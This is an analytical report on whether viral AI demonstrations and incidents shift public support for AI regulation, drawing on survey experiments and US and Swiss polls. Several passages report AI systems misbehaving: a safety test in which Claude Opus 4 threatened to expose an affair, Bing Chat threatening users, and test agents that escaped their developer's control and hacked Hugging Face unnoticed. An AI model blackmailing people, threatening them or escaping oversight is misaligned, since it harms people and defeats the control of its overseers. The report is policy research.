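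This fits with an earlier American experiment on AI, by Bingaman and colleagues in 2021, which used a one-sentence warning that mentioned the end of humanity. The experiment also used pictures, including some of frightening AIs from films. Support for developing AI was 55% among people who got the warning and 58% among people who got no message. The invented news article in *Science Communication*, which was much longer, seems to have had a larger effect even though it didn't describe an apocalypse.

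Researchers have also tested whether frightening words affect opinion. Opponents of autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", and critics accuse these opponents of using science fiction to scare people. Political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young describe in Good Authority an experiment with a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. Calling the weapons "killer robots" made no difference to how many people opposed them. Before asking for views on the weapons, the researchers also tried to bring killer robots to mind for half of the sample by asking which science-fiction films and series they had seen. Overall, this made no significant difference either. Carpenter also found that support for a campaign to ban the weapons was the same with and without "killer robots" in its name. She concludes that people fear the weapons themselves rather than the label.

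The exception was people who had seen a lot of science fiction, who were more opposed to the weapons, and more so if the questions about films came first. This could mean films affect people who know them well. But Carpenter and Young didn't assign anyone to watch films, so science fiction fans may just be different from other people. A result that appears in only one part of a sample is also more likely to be a fluke.

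The main part of Hou and colleagues' experiment also tested wording. They gave 718 people neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems. Half read versions in which AI "thinks" and "makes decisions", and half read versions without such humanlike terms. The humanlike wording made little or no difference to their views on responsibility for harm, losing control of AI, AI replacing workers, safety testing or AI's effect on society. The content of the frightening articles changed people's views far more than the wording did.

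So there is little sign that vividness persuades people much by itself. However, these experiments separate how a message looks from what it is about, which isn't always possible with a real demonstration. OpenAI's Sora clips were themselves the evidence of what the model could do, and a written description of puppies playing in the snow would not have shown that. Likewise, a recording of an AI agent breaking into a computer system could persuade people that the break-in really happened, which a survey scenario can't do. If so, demonstrations would have an advantage because they are better evidence, not because they are more vivid, and that advantage should shrink as people get used to the idea that AI can fake a convincing video.

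### The experiment that is missing

No known study has randomly assigned people to see a real viral AI demonstration and then measured their support for regulation weeks later. Hou and colleagues came closest, because they showed people an account of a real safety test. But they combined it with two other frightening texts, so its own effect is unknown. They also questioned people in the same session and didn't ask about regulation.

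A fifth of a point on a seven-point scale, measured within minutes, could overstate or understate the effect of a viral demonstration. People forget most of what they read in surveys, so the effect is probably smaller a month later. But seeing a real demonstration several times, along with politicians' proposals, could make its effect grow.

A better experiment wouldn't be especially difficult to run. Finding people who hadn't seen the demonstration may be easier than it sounds, since most of the Engagious groups hadn't heard of the Hugging Face hack. Researchers could show half of a large sample an accurate report of a similar incident and the other half a report about something else. A month later, they could ask everyone about licensing, testing and pauses, how strongly they felt, and where AI ranked among the country's problems. If half of the people who saw the incident report also read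 about a workable remedy, the experiment would also test whether fear changes opinions only when people know of a remedy.

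## When could a demonstration lower support for oversight?

None of the experiments on alarming messages found that frightening people about AI made them want less regulation, so if demonstrations do reduce support, impressive ones are more likely to be the cause than frightening ones. An impressive demonstration could make people like AI more and therefore fear it less, lead them to try AI and get used to it, or convince them that their country has to stay ahead of China. Frightening demonstrations might still reduce support in the long run if people hear so many warnings that they stop paying attention.

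### How praise for a technology makes it seem safer

People usually give lower risk ratings to the technologies they find more beneficial. The affect heuristic, in which one general feeling shapes judgements of both risk and benefit, would explain this pattern, which is otherwise odd. Very useful technologies can be safe or dangerous, but societies tend to ban those that are both useless and dangerous, so among those that remain, risk and benefit should rise together if anything.

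*The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) describes two experiments that tested whether feelings could be the reason. In the first, 54 Australian psychology students rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, including cars, pesticides and solar power. Half had unlimited time, while the rest had 5.2 seconds per item. Feelings come faster than analysis, so hurried people should rely on them more, and their risk and benefit ratings should have a stronger inverse relationship.

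For each item, the researchers correlated the students' risk ratings with their benefit ratings. The average correlation was −0.12 without time pressure and −0.37 with it, and the correlation was more negative under pressure for 19 of the 23 items. With fewer than 30 students in each group, the figures for single items are unreliable, but the overall pattern fits the theory. This pattern may also matter for viral clips, which people tend to judge quickly.

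The second experiment is closer to a showpiece. Finucane and colleagues asked 213 students in Oregon to rate nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives before and after reading a short text about each. Each group's texts described either high risks, low risks, high benefits or low benefits. The high-benefit text on nuclear power described almost unlimited electricity without imported oil and did not mention safety. Someone who judged risk and benefit separately would have had no reason to change their risk rating after reading it.

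In general, the texts changed both the risk and benefit ratings. For example, a text about nuclear power's good safety record lowered its average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale and raised its benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02. But many individuals didn't follow this pattern. The texts changed the rating they were about in the intended direction only half of the time. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved the opposite way in 23%.

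In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Texts about high benefits lowered risk ratings by about 0.6 points out of ten. A successful AI demonstration would need to have this effect to lower support for oversight. Texts about low benefits didn't raise risk ratings, so a disappointing product launch may not make AI seem more dangerous.

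It is less clear that feelings cause the effect. Efendic and colleagues point out that neither they nor Finucane's team showed that they do, and that people may just take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good". People could also reason that a country wouldn't get so much of its electricity from nuclear power if the plants were very unsafe. The result itself is fairly solid, and it matters more than the explanation for predicting how an impressive demonstration affects people's worry about AI.

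Neither experiment measured support for regulation, but a rough calculation suggests that the effect would be small. A fall in perceived risk of 0.6 points on a ten-point scale is about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. In Bullock and colleagues' American survey, each additional point of perceived risk was associated with about half a point more support for slowing AI. A showpiece as effective as the texts about high benefits would therefore lower that support by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, and only if the whole correlation were causal.

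### Good news about AI and the environment

In an experiment on AI, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) asked about rules, though not safety rules. They gave 2,142 Americans a positive text, a negative text or no text. The positive text described how AI could cut buildings' energy use by about 8% by 2050 under current policies and by 40% with stronger ones. The negative text warned that putting AI into every Google search would take as much electricity as Ireland uses. Half of the texts cited a scientific study and half cited a news article.

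People answered on scales from −100 to 100. The table shows how far each kind of text moved the average answer, compared with people who read nothing.

| Question | Positive text | Negative text |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be good for the environment? | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Will AI be good for humanity? | +1.8 (could be chance) | −10.5 |
| Should AI companies face stricter environmental regulation? | −4.2 (could be chance) | +5.4 |

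Brodeur and colleagues overstate their evidence when they report in their summary that positive messages lowered support for regulation. Across the two versions of the message combined, the fall of 4.2 points narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.069), even on a lenient test that looked only for a fall. The version citing a news article did produce a significant fall, of 6.0 points. However, citing journalists rather than scientists made almost no difference to the other results, so there is little reason to trust the news result more than the combined one.

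The fall may still be real, since its size is about what the rest of the table would lead one to expect. After both the positive and the negative texts, support for regulation moved about a fifth as far as beliefs about the environment did. As in the *Science Communication* experiment, people changed their minds about AI much more than about whether to regulate it. Even after the positive texts, the average answer on regulation would have been about 37, well on the side of stricter rules.

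The positive text also hardly changed people's expectations of how AI would affect humanity, while the negative text made them more pessimistic. If this holds for demonstrations, a video of AI doing something useful may reassure people about that use but not about catastrophe. The two texts aren't quite comparable, though, because the positive one was mostly about buildings and the negative one was about AI in general.

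### People can like AI and want it regulated

The affect heuristic would lower support for regulation only if people who see more benefit in AI want fewer rules for it. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues examined this link in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2022), using a May 2021 survey of 3,524 American adults. They asked respondents whether AI would benefit them and society, and whether it should be used, "carefully managed" and regulated by the government. They also asked about particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and weapons.

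People who expected more benefit from AI were much keener on using it. Expected benefit had far less to do with whether they wanted AI managed or regulated, and this was generally true of the particular uses too. Some groups showed the opposite of what the affect heuristic would suggest. Older and more conservative people expected less benefit from AI and were less keen on its use, but they were also less supportive of government regulation. People with higher incomes and city residents expected more benefit and were more likely to want AI regulated.

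This makes sense if people think of AI as they think of medicines, which most people value but also want tested. Political beliefs probably matter too, since a conservative who distrusts AI may distrust regulators even more. The survey is weak evidence about demonstrations because it took place before ChatGPT, when many people had little experience of AI. It also compared different people at one time, so an experiment could still find that raising someone's opinion of AI makes that person want fewer rules.

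### Trying ChatGPT

A demonstration can also lead people to try the product, and what seemed strange may come to seem ordinary, as happened with in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) directly tested the effect of use in *Rage Against the Machine?*. In July 2023, they gave 1,041 working-age adults in the United Kingdom three tasks: improving an email about a dispute at work, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a complicated text. They encouraged a random half to use ChatGPT and told the others not to.

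Using ChatGPT made people more positive about AI, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. Users were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial. They were also 7 to 10 points less likely to agree that AI seriously threatens humanity, or that the government should limit the use of some forms of AI. This is the clearest experimental evidence that contact with an impressive AI system can lower both worry about AI and support for a restriction on it.

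Users' support for government action fell only in some areas. They were more in favour of the government providing training for workers, and placed themselves further to the left politically. They were no more afraid of losing their own jobs. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that users expected to do well out of AI themselves but worried about people who wouldn't. If so, a good experience with AI may turn people against restricting the technology while making them more willing to help those it harms.

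The question about limits was vague. Someone who doesn't want the government to limit how people use ChatGPT may still want outside experts to test the next model before its release. The participants also answered soon after tasks that suited ChatGPT well, and most users rated it as useful. A session in which ChatGPT invented a legal case might have had a different effect.

All the participants already had ChatGPT accounts, although 23% said they never used them. The researchers think this made their estimates conservative, because newcomers would have been more amazed. But people who open an account may also be more inclined than others to like the product. The experiment also took place when AI was still new to most workplaces. The University of St.Gallen notes in *Does AI change what people expect from government* that people may see more risk to their own jobs as companies use AI more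 widely.

### Working for an algorithm

Another experiment suggests that contact with AI alone isn't enough. In February 2023, researchers recruited American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs, and 1,502 completed the study. Each worker learned that either an algorithm or a named member of staff had chosen their next task. Some got the task they wanted, which paid $3, and others got one that paid $1. The work was the same for everyone, so the researchers could compare how hard people worked.

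Several days later, a seemingly unrelated survey asked the workers whether algorithms should replace human officials in decisions such as where to send police patrols and who should receive food stamps. Having had an algorithm as a boss made no detectable difference to their answers, even among workers the algorithm had denied the better-paid task. Yet workers with an algorithmic boss had been less satisfied and had put in less effort, and one complained that an algorithm "doesn't know me personally".

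What the workers read did affect their views. They were randomly assigned to rate expert comments that were mostly positive about AI, mostly negative about it, or about fashion. Those who read positive comments were 12 percentage points more likely than those who read about fashion to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building. Those who read negative comments were 8 points less likely than the fashion group to support it. Positive comments also persuaded people who had started out sceptical. The comments had little effect on support for using AI in decisions about punishing individuals, such as whether to grant parole.

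This experiment measured whether people would let governments use AI, not whether they wanted governments to regulate it, and O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' survey shows that the two can differ. The experiment still helps explain the British result. The British participants controlled ChatGPT and found it useful, while the American workers were subject to an algorithm's decision. Seeing that AI is useful may therefore reassure people more than getting used to it does. If so, most viral demonstrations could reassure people to some extent, because they show AI being useful or skilled.

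It is harder to say whether years of use have the same effect as half an hour. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also surveyed 425 students who had just taken a graduate course in AI, most of whom had worked in technical fields. The students' support for using AI was 1.17 points higher than the public's on a five-point scale, but they supported government regulation about as much as the public did, and careful management slightly more. They were also younger, richer and more liberal than the public, so familiarity may not explain the results. Still, knowing AI well evidently didn't stop them from wanting oversight.

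The Phoenix Center, an American think tank, argues that familiarity with AI at work "does not breed comfort", because the people who use it most can see what it might mean for their own jobs. A viral demonstration could make these workers want more rules, though perhaps about employment rather than safety.

### Falling behind China

A demonstration might also lower support for regulation by making AI seem too important to slow down. A frightening demonstration could do this as easily as an impressive one. After reading about the software vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview found, for example, one person might have concluded that such a model needs a licence, and another that the United States must have it before China does. A striking model from a Chinese company would make the second conclusion more tempting.

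American politicians who oppose strict rules often make this argument. In Swartz (2026), *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, the polling firm Change Research names President Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks among them. The firm surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026, and a majority preferred stricter rules even if the country might lose its lead over China as a result. Republicans were less enthusiastic than Democrats and independents, but more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, even when the question mentioned China.

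Survey answers depend on the trade-off in the question. In March 2025, the firm surveyed 2,299 registered voters. A majority supported keeping America's lead in AI and slowing China's progress, but a majority also preferred stricter rules at home even if they made American companies less competitive. Swartz explains that voters want both the lead and the safety rules, and most choose the rules when they can't have both. A politician can therefore truthfully cite majority support for beating China while opposing rules that a majority also supports.

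The trade-off questions are also slanted. The 2026 question presented stricter rules as definite but the loss of the lead as only a possibility. People might answer differently if they were told that China would gain a military advantage, or if they were asked about a particular rule. Rivalry is a much better argument against pauses and bans than against reporting or testing, because incident reporting would hardly slow a company down.

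More importantly, nobody in these polls had just watched a demonstration. The polls are good evidence that mentioning China doesn't remove majority support for stricter rules, but they can't show whether support would have been higher without the mention. Researchers could test this by showing people the same impressive AI system, telling half that a Chinese company made it and half that an American company did, and asking everyone about the same rules.

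### When alarms come to nothing

Repeated warnings about AI could lead people to stop responding, much as office workers eventually ignore a fire alarm that goes off every week without a fire. People might decide that the warnings are unreliable, and so see less risk. Or they might still believe the warnings but feel less each time, in which case they would probably pay less attention to AI before their support for oversight fell. Denial, which some psychologists expect when a threat seems hopeless, is a separate effect and could follow a single message.

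Exaggerated coverage of the blackmail test can make the warning look like a false alarm later. Someone who read in a headline that an AI model would blackmail them, and then used AI for a year without trouble, has some reason to distrust the next headline, even though that prediction did not come from the test itself. Safety advocates therefore have a self-interested reason to correct exaggerated reports, as well as an ethical one.

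Incidents such as the Hugging Face hack aren't false alarms, but if a series of them did little lasting harm, people might come to see them as a normal drawback of the technology. They might still dread AI, as people continued to dread nuclear power after it came to seem more familiar. However, many things other than repeated alarms could explain the nuclear case.

The AI experiments described so far can't settle the matter either, because each gave people alarming material on a single occasion. Brodeur and colleagues list repeated exposure among the questions for future research. To test its effect, researchers could send one group accurate reports of minor incidents over several months, send a comparison group other news, and then give both groups the same serious warning. If the first group reacted less, they could check whether its members trusted the warning less or were just tired of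 the subject.

### Less worry does not always mean less support

Demonstrations that show off AI probably reduce worry about it. Reading about a technology's benefits makes people think it less risky, and British adults who used ChatGPT became less likely to see AI as a threat. There is much less evidence that these demonstrations also reduce support for rules. Using ChatGPT made people less willing to let the government limit some forms of AI, while good news about the environment had an uncertain effect on support for environmental rules. Rivalry with China and repeated alarms could also lower support, but the polls and experiments above don't show that either has.

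An impressive demonstration is more likely to weaken support for limits, pauses and bans than for independent testing or incident reporting. People who have come to like AI have reason to oppose a measure that would take it away or delay the next version, but much less reason to object to safety checks.

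## Did public opinion move after the big AI demonstrations and incidents?

Unlike survey experiments, polls can show whether national opinion changed in the months around a real demonstration, but they are much less useful for explaining why. The polling record begins in 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at the board game Go.

### South Korea after AlphaGo

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, four games to one. *Us vs. Them* (2017) describes interviews about the match with 22 people, who talked about AlphaGo as an "other", more like a rival to humans than a piece of software. The study links fear of such technology to the prospect of AI exceeding human intelligence. AlphaGo could only play Go, so any fear was about what later systems might do.

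Other South Koreans reacted with enthusiasm. Gizmodo, citing the *Korea Herald*, described adults and children flocking to Go academies, and an editorial in the same newspaper urged the country to pursue AI. AlphaGo is an early example of a demonstration that made AI seem too important to miss out on. The twenty-two interviews can't show how many South Koreans were frightened, and they covered how people saw AlphaGo, not what the government should do.

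### Switzerland before and after ChatGPT

Public opinion around ChatGPT's release is better documented, because a Swiss team happened to run a survey ten months before it. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) compares responses from 1,514 people in January and February 2022 with responses from 1,488 in July and August 2023. The team matched both samples to the Swiss population on age, gender and language region, and gave everyone the same short definition of AI.

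Participants judged how acceptable it would be for an organisation to hand over each of seven kinds of decision to AI, and how much control people should keep. They could choose human decisions without AI, human decisions with AI help, AI decisions that a human can override, or AI decisions with no human involved.

The share of answers calling AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%, and support for human-only decisions rose from 18% to 26%. With samples of this size, a difference of more than about three points is unlikely to be chance, so opinion almost certainly changed. Acceptance fell significantly in four of the seven scenarios. The gaps by gender, language region and education also widened.

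It is much less certain that ChatGPT caused the change. The surveys were 17 months apart, and much else happened in between. Image generators such as DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion came out in 2022. Bing Chat sent users threatening messages in February 2023, and the open letter calling for a pause followed in March. Russia invaded Ukraine less than two weeks after the first survey ended, which could have made people gloomier about many things. Two surveys also can't show whether acceptance was already falling before the first one. That is quite possible, since American support for regulation was rising before ChatGPT.

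Baumann and colleagues describe the result as an association with the "generative AI boom", which is broader than one product. They found that the share of Swiss news articles mentioning AI roughly tripled, and that members of parliament raised the subject far more often. Many participants had probably read about ChatGPT more than they had used it. That might explain why Swiss opinion became less favorable, while British adults who used ChatGPT in an experiment that summer became more positive about AI.

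The Swiss questions were also about using AI, not regulating it. Wanting a human to make medical decisions is close to wanting a rule that requires one, but some people would leave that choice to hospitals.

### Americans became more worried in 2023, then stopped

The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The figures below, from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), are the percentages who were more concerned than excited.

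| Year | All adults | Aged 18 to 29 | Aged 50 to 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 41 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 43 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 59 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 56 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 52 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 47 |

The large rise in concern came between December 2022 and early August 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so the December survey took place just after the launch, and concern then was only one point higher than the year before. If ChatGPT did alarm people, it did so over the following months, as they heard more about it and as Bing Chat, the pause letter and warnings of extinction reached the news.

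Hearing more about AI wasn't enough to cause the rise in concern. According to Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023), the share of people who had heard a lot about AI grew from 26% to 33%. But in December 2022, people who had heard a lot were less likely to be mostly concerned than people who had heard a little (31% against 39%). If people had only moved from the second group to the first and adopted its views, concern would have fallen slightly. Instead, it rose by 16 points among those who had heard a lot and 19 points among those who had heard a little, probably because what they were hearing had changed.

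The overall figure hardly changed in the three years after 2023. Sora's videos and the test in which Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose an affair both went viral in this period, but neither visibly changed the average. The 2026 survey ran from 22 to 28 June, just before the Hugging Face hack.

Although concern has stayed flat on average, since 2023 it has risen 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. Estimates for a single age group are less precise than those for all adults, but these shifts are too large and steady to dismiss. Worry about jobs is a simpler explanation for the rise among younger adults than demonstrations, which could in principle alarm the young while older adults get used to them. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73%, compared with an increase from 69% to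 72% among people aged 50 to 64.

Gallup's annual series follows a different pattern. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. The eight-point rise in the last year returned the figure to about its 2023 level after a dip. Someone who looked only at the figures since 2025 could attribute that rise to a frightening AI story from the past year. Under-30s again account for much of the recent rise, going from 36% to 47% in a year.

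### A hack in July and warnings in September

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped the controlled test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Neither company noticed at first. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who investigated the attack, found that about 700 agents had taken part. The incident closely fits the theory of risk perception. The agents' escape from their developer's control should cause dread, and the delay in noticing it suggests that experts understood their own systems poorly.

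Lange (2026), in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, reports that in September a researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned because he feared AI could be on a path to wipe out humanity. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of this happening within a decade at more than 10%. Major AI companies were also calling for slower development and more oversight. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news about those calls.

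The September warnings, which weren't demonstrations, came only a few weeks after the hack, and some people must have interpreted each in light of the other. Polls from the autumn therefore measure reactions to both together. The warnings may have reached more people, since most participants in the Engagious focus groups that summer hadn't heard of the hack.

### The questions that pollsters repeated

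The table includes only questions for which the same pollster had an earlier figure. This excludes most of the many polls that produced alarming headlines that autumn, because their questions were asked only once.

| Question and pollster | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI do more harm than good in your daily life? (Quinnipiac) | 44% in April 2025 | 55% in March 2026 |
| The same question | 55% in March 2026 | 53% in September 2026 |
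| Is the government doing too little to regulate AI? (Quinnipiac) | 69% in April 2025 | 74% in March 2026 |
| Is AI having a negative impact on society? (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% in August 2026 | 39% in September 2026 |
| Do you want more regulation of AI? (Navigator) | 60% in December 2025 | 66% in October 2026 |
| Do you oppose using AI to choose military targets? (Reuters/Ipsos) | 49% in August 2025 | 57% in October 2026 |

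The biggest change came before the hack. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the source of the March figures, found that the share of Americans expecting harm from AI rose by 11 points over the year. The share expecting more good than harm fell by four points and the share with no opinion fell by seven, so much of the rise may have been people making up their minds. Over the same period, the share who had used AI to research something rose from 37% to 51%. The share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%, a larger increase than the rise in pessimism.

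Quinnipiac University Poll asked about harm again six months later, in a release also titled *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By then people had had time to hear about both the hack and the resignation at Anthropic. Expectations of harm were two points lower, which is no real change. This is the most direct evidence that the events of the summer didn't transform opinion. But the question was about daily life, and someone could have become afraid of AI agents without expecting one to harm them day to day.

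Lange reports that the figure rose to 39%, the highest since Reuters/Ipsos began asking the question in March. With 1,277 respondents and a three-point margin of error on each poll, a three-point rise in one month could easily be chance.

The six-point rise in demand for regulation, reported in Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is more impressive. If each of the two polls had about a thousand respondents, a rise of this size would be somewhat larger than chance usually produces. But the polls were ten months apart, and the hack happened seven months after the first. Quinnipiac's figures suggest that support for regulation was already growing during 2025 and early 2026, so some of the rise may predate the hack.

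The change in opinion on military targets appears in a Taiwanese report on the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026). The October figure is for registered voters. The United States had gone to war with Iran in the meantime, which is a more obvious cause of the change than anything that happened at Hugging Face.

Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reports that 61% of Americans believed in May 2023 that AI could threaten civilisation. In October 2026, 62% of registered voters worried that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future. The two polls used different questions and sampled different groups, so the similar figures are weak evidence that opinion stayed the same. The 2023 figure does suggest that a large share of Americans could already imagine an AI catastrophe long before any agent hacked a company.

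### What Americans wanted that autumn

The other 2026 polls can't show whether opinion changed, but they show how much support strict rules had by the time of the hack and the warnings, and how much the wording of the question affects the answers.

Within about two weeks, three pollsters asked about the pace of AI development. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said slowing development would be a good thing and 13% said it would be a bad thing, while the rest were unsure or didn't answer. In an AP-NORC Center survey of 2,140 adults, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Quinnipiac gave people four options, and 77% chose either slowing down (47%) or stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety (30%).

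The difference between 55% and 77% is twice as large as any change over time in the table above, and could be mistaken for a large swing in public opinion over the eight days between the polls. Only Quinnipiac offered stopping as an option, and more people chose slowing down than stopping. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly reports that Americans wanted AI development slowed but not stopped. It also found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

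Support for rules was at least as broad. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% opposed it. International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026) reports that 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans in the October Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted stricter regulation. But support was already high a year earlier. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reports that in August 2025, 68% favoured regulating AI for public safety and 67% thought AI would have consequences that people couldn't control.

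Few people trusted those in charge. Seventy-four percent told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in AI company leaders. In the AP-NORC survey, 31% approved of President Trump's handling of AI, and 39% said neither party could be trusted to do a good job. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, majorities across the political spectrum thought the government had done too little. When Navigator let people choose the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, 48% picked independent experts outside government and industry, 33% picked a new federal agency and 21% picked AI companies. This matters because fear appeals work better when people believe in a remedy. Many frightened Americans evidently could imagine a remedy, but they wanted someone other than politicians or executives to run it.

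Even after AI agents carried out a hack on their own, 52% of people told Quinnipiac they were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing it. In October, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, compared with 74% for foreign competition and 60% for illegal immigration. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, who mentioned the robots in *Terminator* and said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". His comments closely fit the definition of dread risk, but his main concern was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

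### How much room support had to rise

Suppose a demonstration wins over one in ten of the people who don't yet hold a view, and puts nobody off. Support then rises less when fewer people are undecided beforehand, which is the ceiling effect. The starting figures below come from Quinnipiac, Navigator and Reuters/Ipsos. The last column is the margin of error for a change between two simple polls of 1,000 people.

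| View | Share at the start | Share after the demonstration | Rise in points | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies should have to meet independent standards | 86% | 87.4% | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| AI needs more regulation | 60% | 64% | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Slowing AI down would be good | 55% | 59.5% | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Companies should stop until someone can evaluate safety | 30% | 37% | 7.0 | 4.1 |
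| AI is one of the top five issues | 7% | 16.3% | 9.3 | 2.8 |

The demonstration is equally persuasive in every row. A poll that asked about a halt or about priorities would probably detect its effect, but one that asked only about independent standards would almost certainly miss it. To raise support for independent standards by even three points, a demonstration would have to convert more than a fifth of the people not already in favour. Margins of error in real polls are usually a little wider, because pollsters adjust their samples to match the population.

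The true rise in the first row of the example could be even smaller than 1.4 points. When 86% of people already support a measure, the rest may include many who firmly oppose government rules of any kind, and they would be harder to persuade than the average doubter.

A ceiling could keep support from rising but not from falling, so the high figures are good evidence that neither impressive demonstrations nor repeated alarms had made the public hostile to oversight. A ceiling also doesn't explain why Quinnipiac's figure for expected harm didn't move, since at 55% it had plenty of room to rise.

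### AI against inflation, crime and taxes

The clearest change in 2026 was that more people considered AI a priority. Navigator asked people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share who included AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, the largest growth of any issue that year. By then, AI ranked level with crime and taxes, but 61% chose inflation and living costs, 44% chose the economy and jobs, and 41% chose health care. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for warning about AI, said in October that it wasn't most Americans' top concern and shouldn't be.

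AI gained four points between December and August, and the hack happened near the end of that period. AI then gained ten points in two months. If the hack had directly caused most of the increase, one would expect a larger jump by August. The faster rise coincided with the researchers' warnings, the companies' calls for a slowdown and the last weeks of an election campaign. The hack may still have mattered, because news of it took time to spread and it made the warnings easier to believe. But the figures don't show how much of the rise was due to the hack and how much to these other events.

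Navigator's figures make it less certain that salience rose much more than support for regulation. Support for more regulation rose from 60% to 66%, which is 6 of the 40 points available, or 15%. The share of respondents naming AI as a top-five issue rose from 7% to 21%, which is 14 of the 93 points available, also 15%. By this measure the two rose equally, and the apparent difference comes entirely from support starting closer to 100%.

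The change in salience may still have been greater. Respondents can agree that AI needs more regulation without giving anything up, but to add AI to a list of five issues, they have to leave off another, such as health care. Politicians also probably notice when the number of voters who want action on an issue triples, however much further it could have risen.

Both figures include concerns about AI other than safety. When Navigator asked people to name their top two concerns about AI, 44% chose safety and security, a category that ran from scams and cyberattacks to threats to humanity. The economy and the effects on society each got 35%. Some of the 21% may therefore have been thinking of jobs, or of data centres, which 56% of voters wanted to restrict in October. But workers who fear being replaced by AI may have chosen "jobs and the economy" instead, in which case the 21% understates concern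 about AI.

### The November 2026 midterms

Elections are a harder test of salience, because voters choose between candidates who differ on many issues. The Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale describes AI as a newly prominent issue that candidates of both parties campaigned on. They talked about job losses, electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. None of these complaints obviously came from a viral demonstration of dangerous AI behaviour.

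Transformer, a publication about AI policy, concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI didn't seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. This fits the AP-NORC survey, in which 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21% trusted the Republicans more. Voters can care a lot about an issue and still have no reason to switch parties over it if they see little difference between the two.

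Transformer also noted that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, while those in favour of safety rules did well. This is weaker evidence about voters than it sounds, because a group's record depends on which candidates it backed. In a year of large Democratic gains, a group that backed more Democrats would have looked successful whatever people thought about AI.

The election could still affect regulation. Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although it would need President Trump's signature. WilmerHale expected AI to top the new Congress's agenda. Politicians may act on an issue they think is becoming important, even if it decided few votes this time.

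### How much of the movement came from demonstrations?

The evidence for a change in opinion is strongest for ChatGPT. Concern rose by 14 points in the United States in about eight months, acceptance fell in Switzerland over a longer period that included those months, and people in both countries were suddenly hearing much more about AI. A purely local cause is unlikely because opinion shifted in both countries. But OpenAI released ChatGPT as a product for people to try, and concern grew while people were also reading about threats from Bing Chat and warnings from experts. The AI boom as a whole probably caused much of the change. We can't tell from these surveys how much ChatGPT's own abilities contributed, and the surveys didn't include the same question about regulation before and after its release.

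The polls are consistent with the Hugging Face hack having raised support for regulation by anywhere from zero to a few points. Support in Navigator's polling has risen six points since December, a period that includes months before the hack and weeks of warnings after it, so six points is a sensible upper limit on the visible rise. The hack's effect could be larger only if something else was lowering support at the same time.

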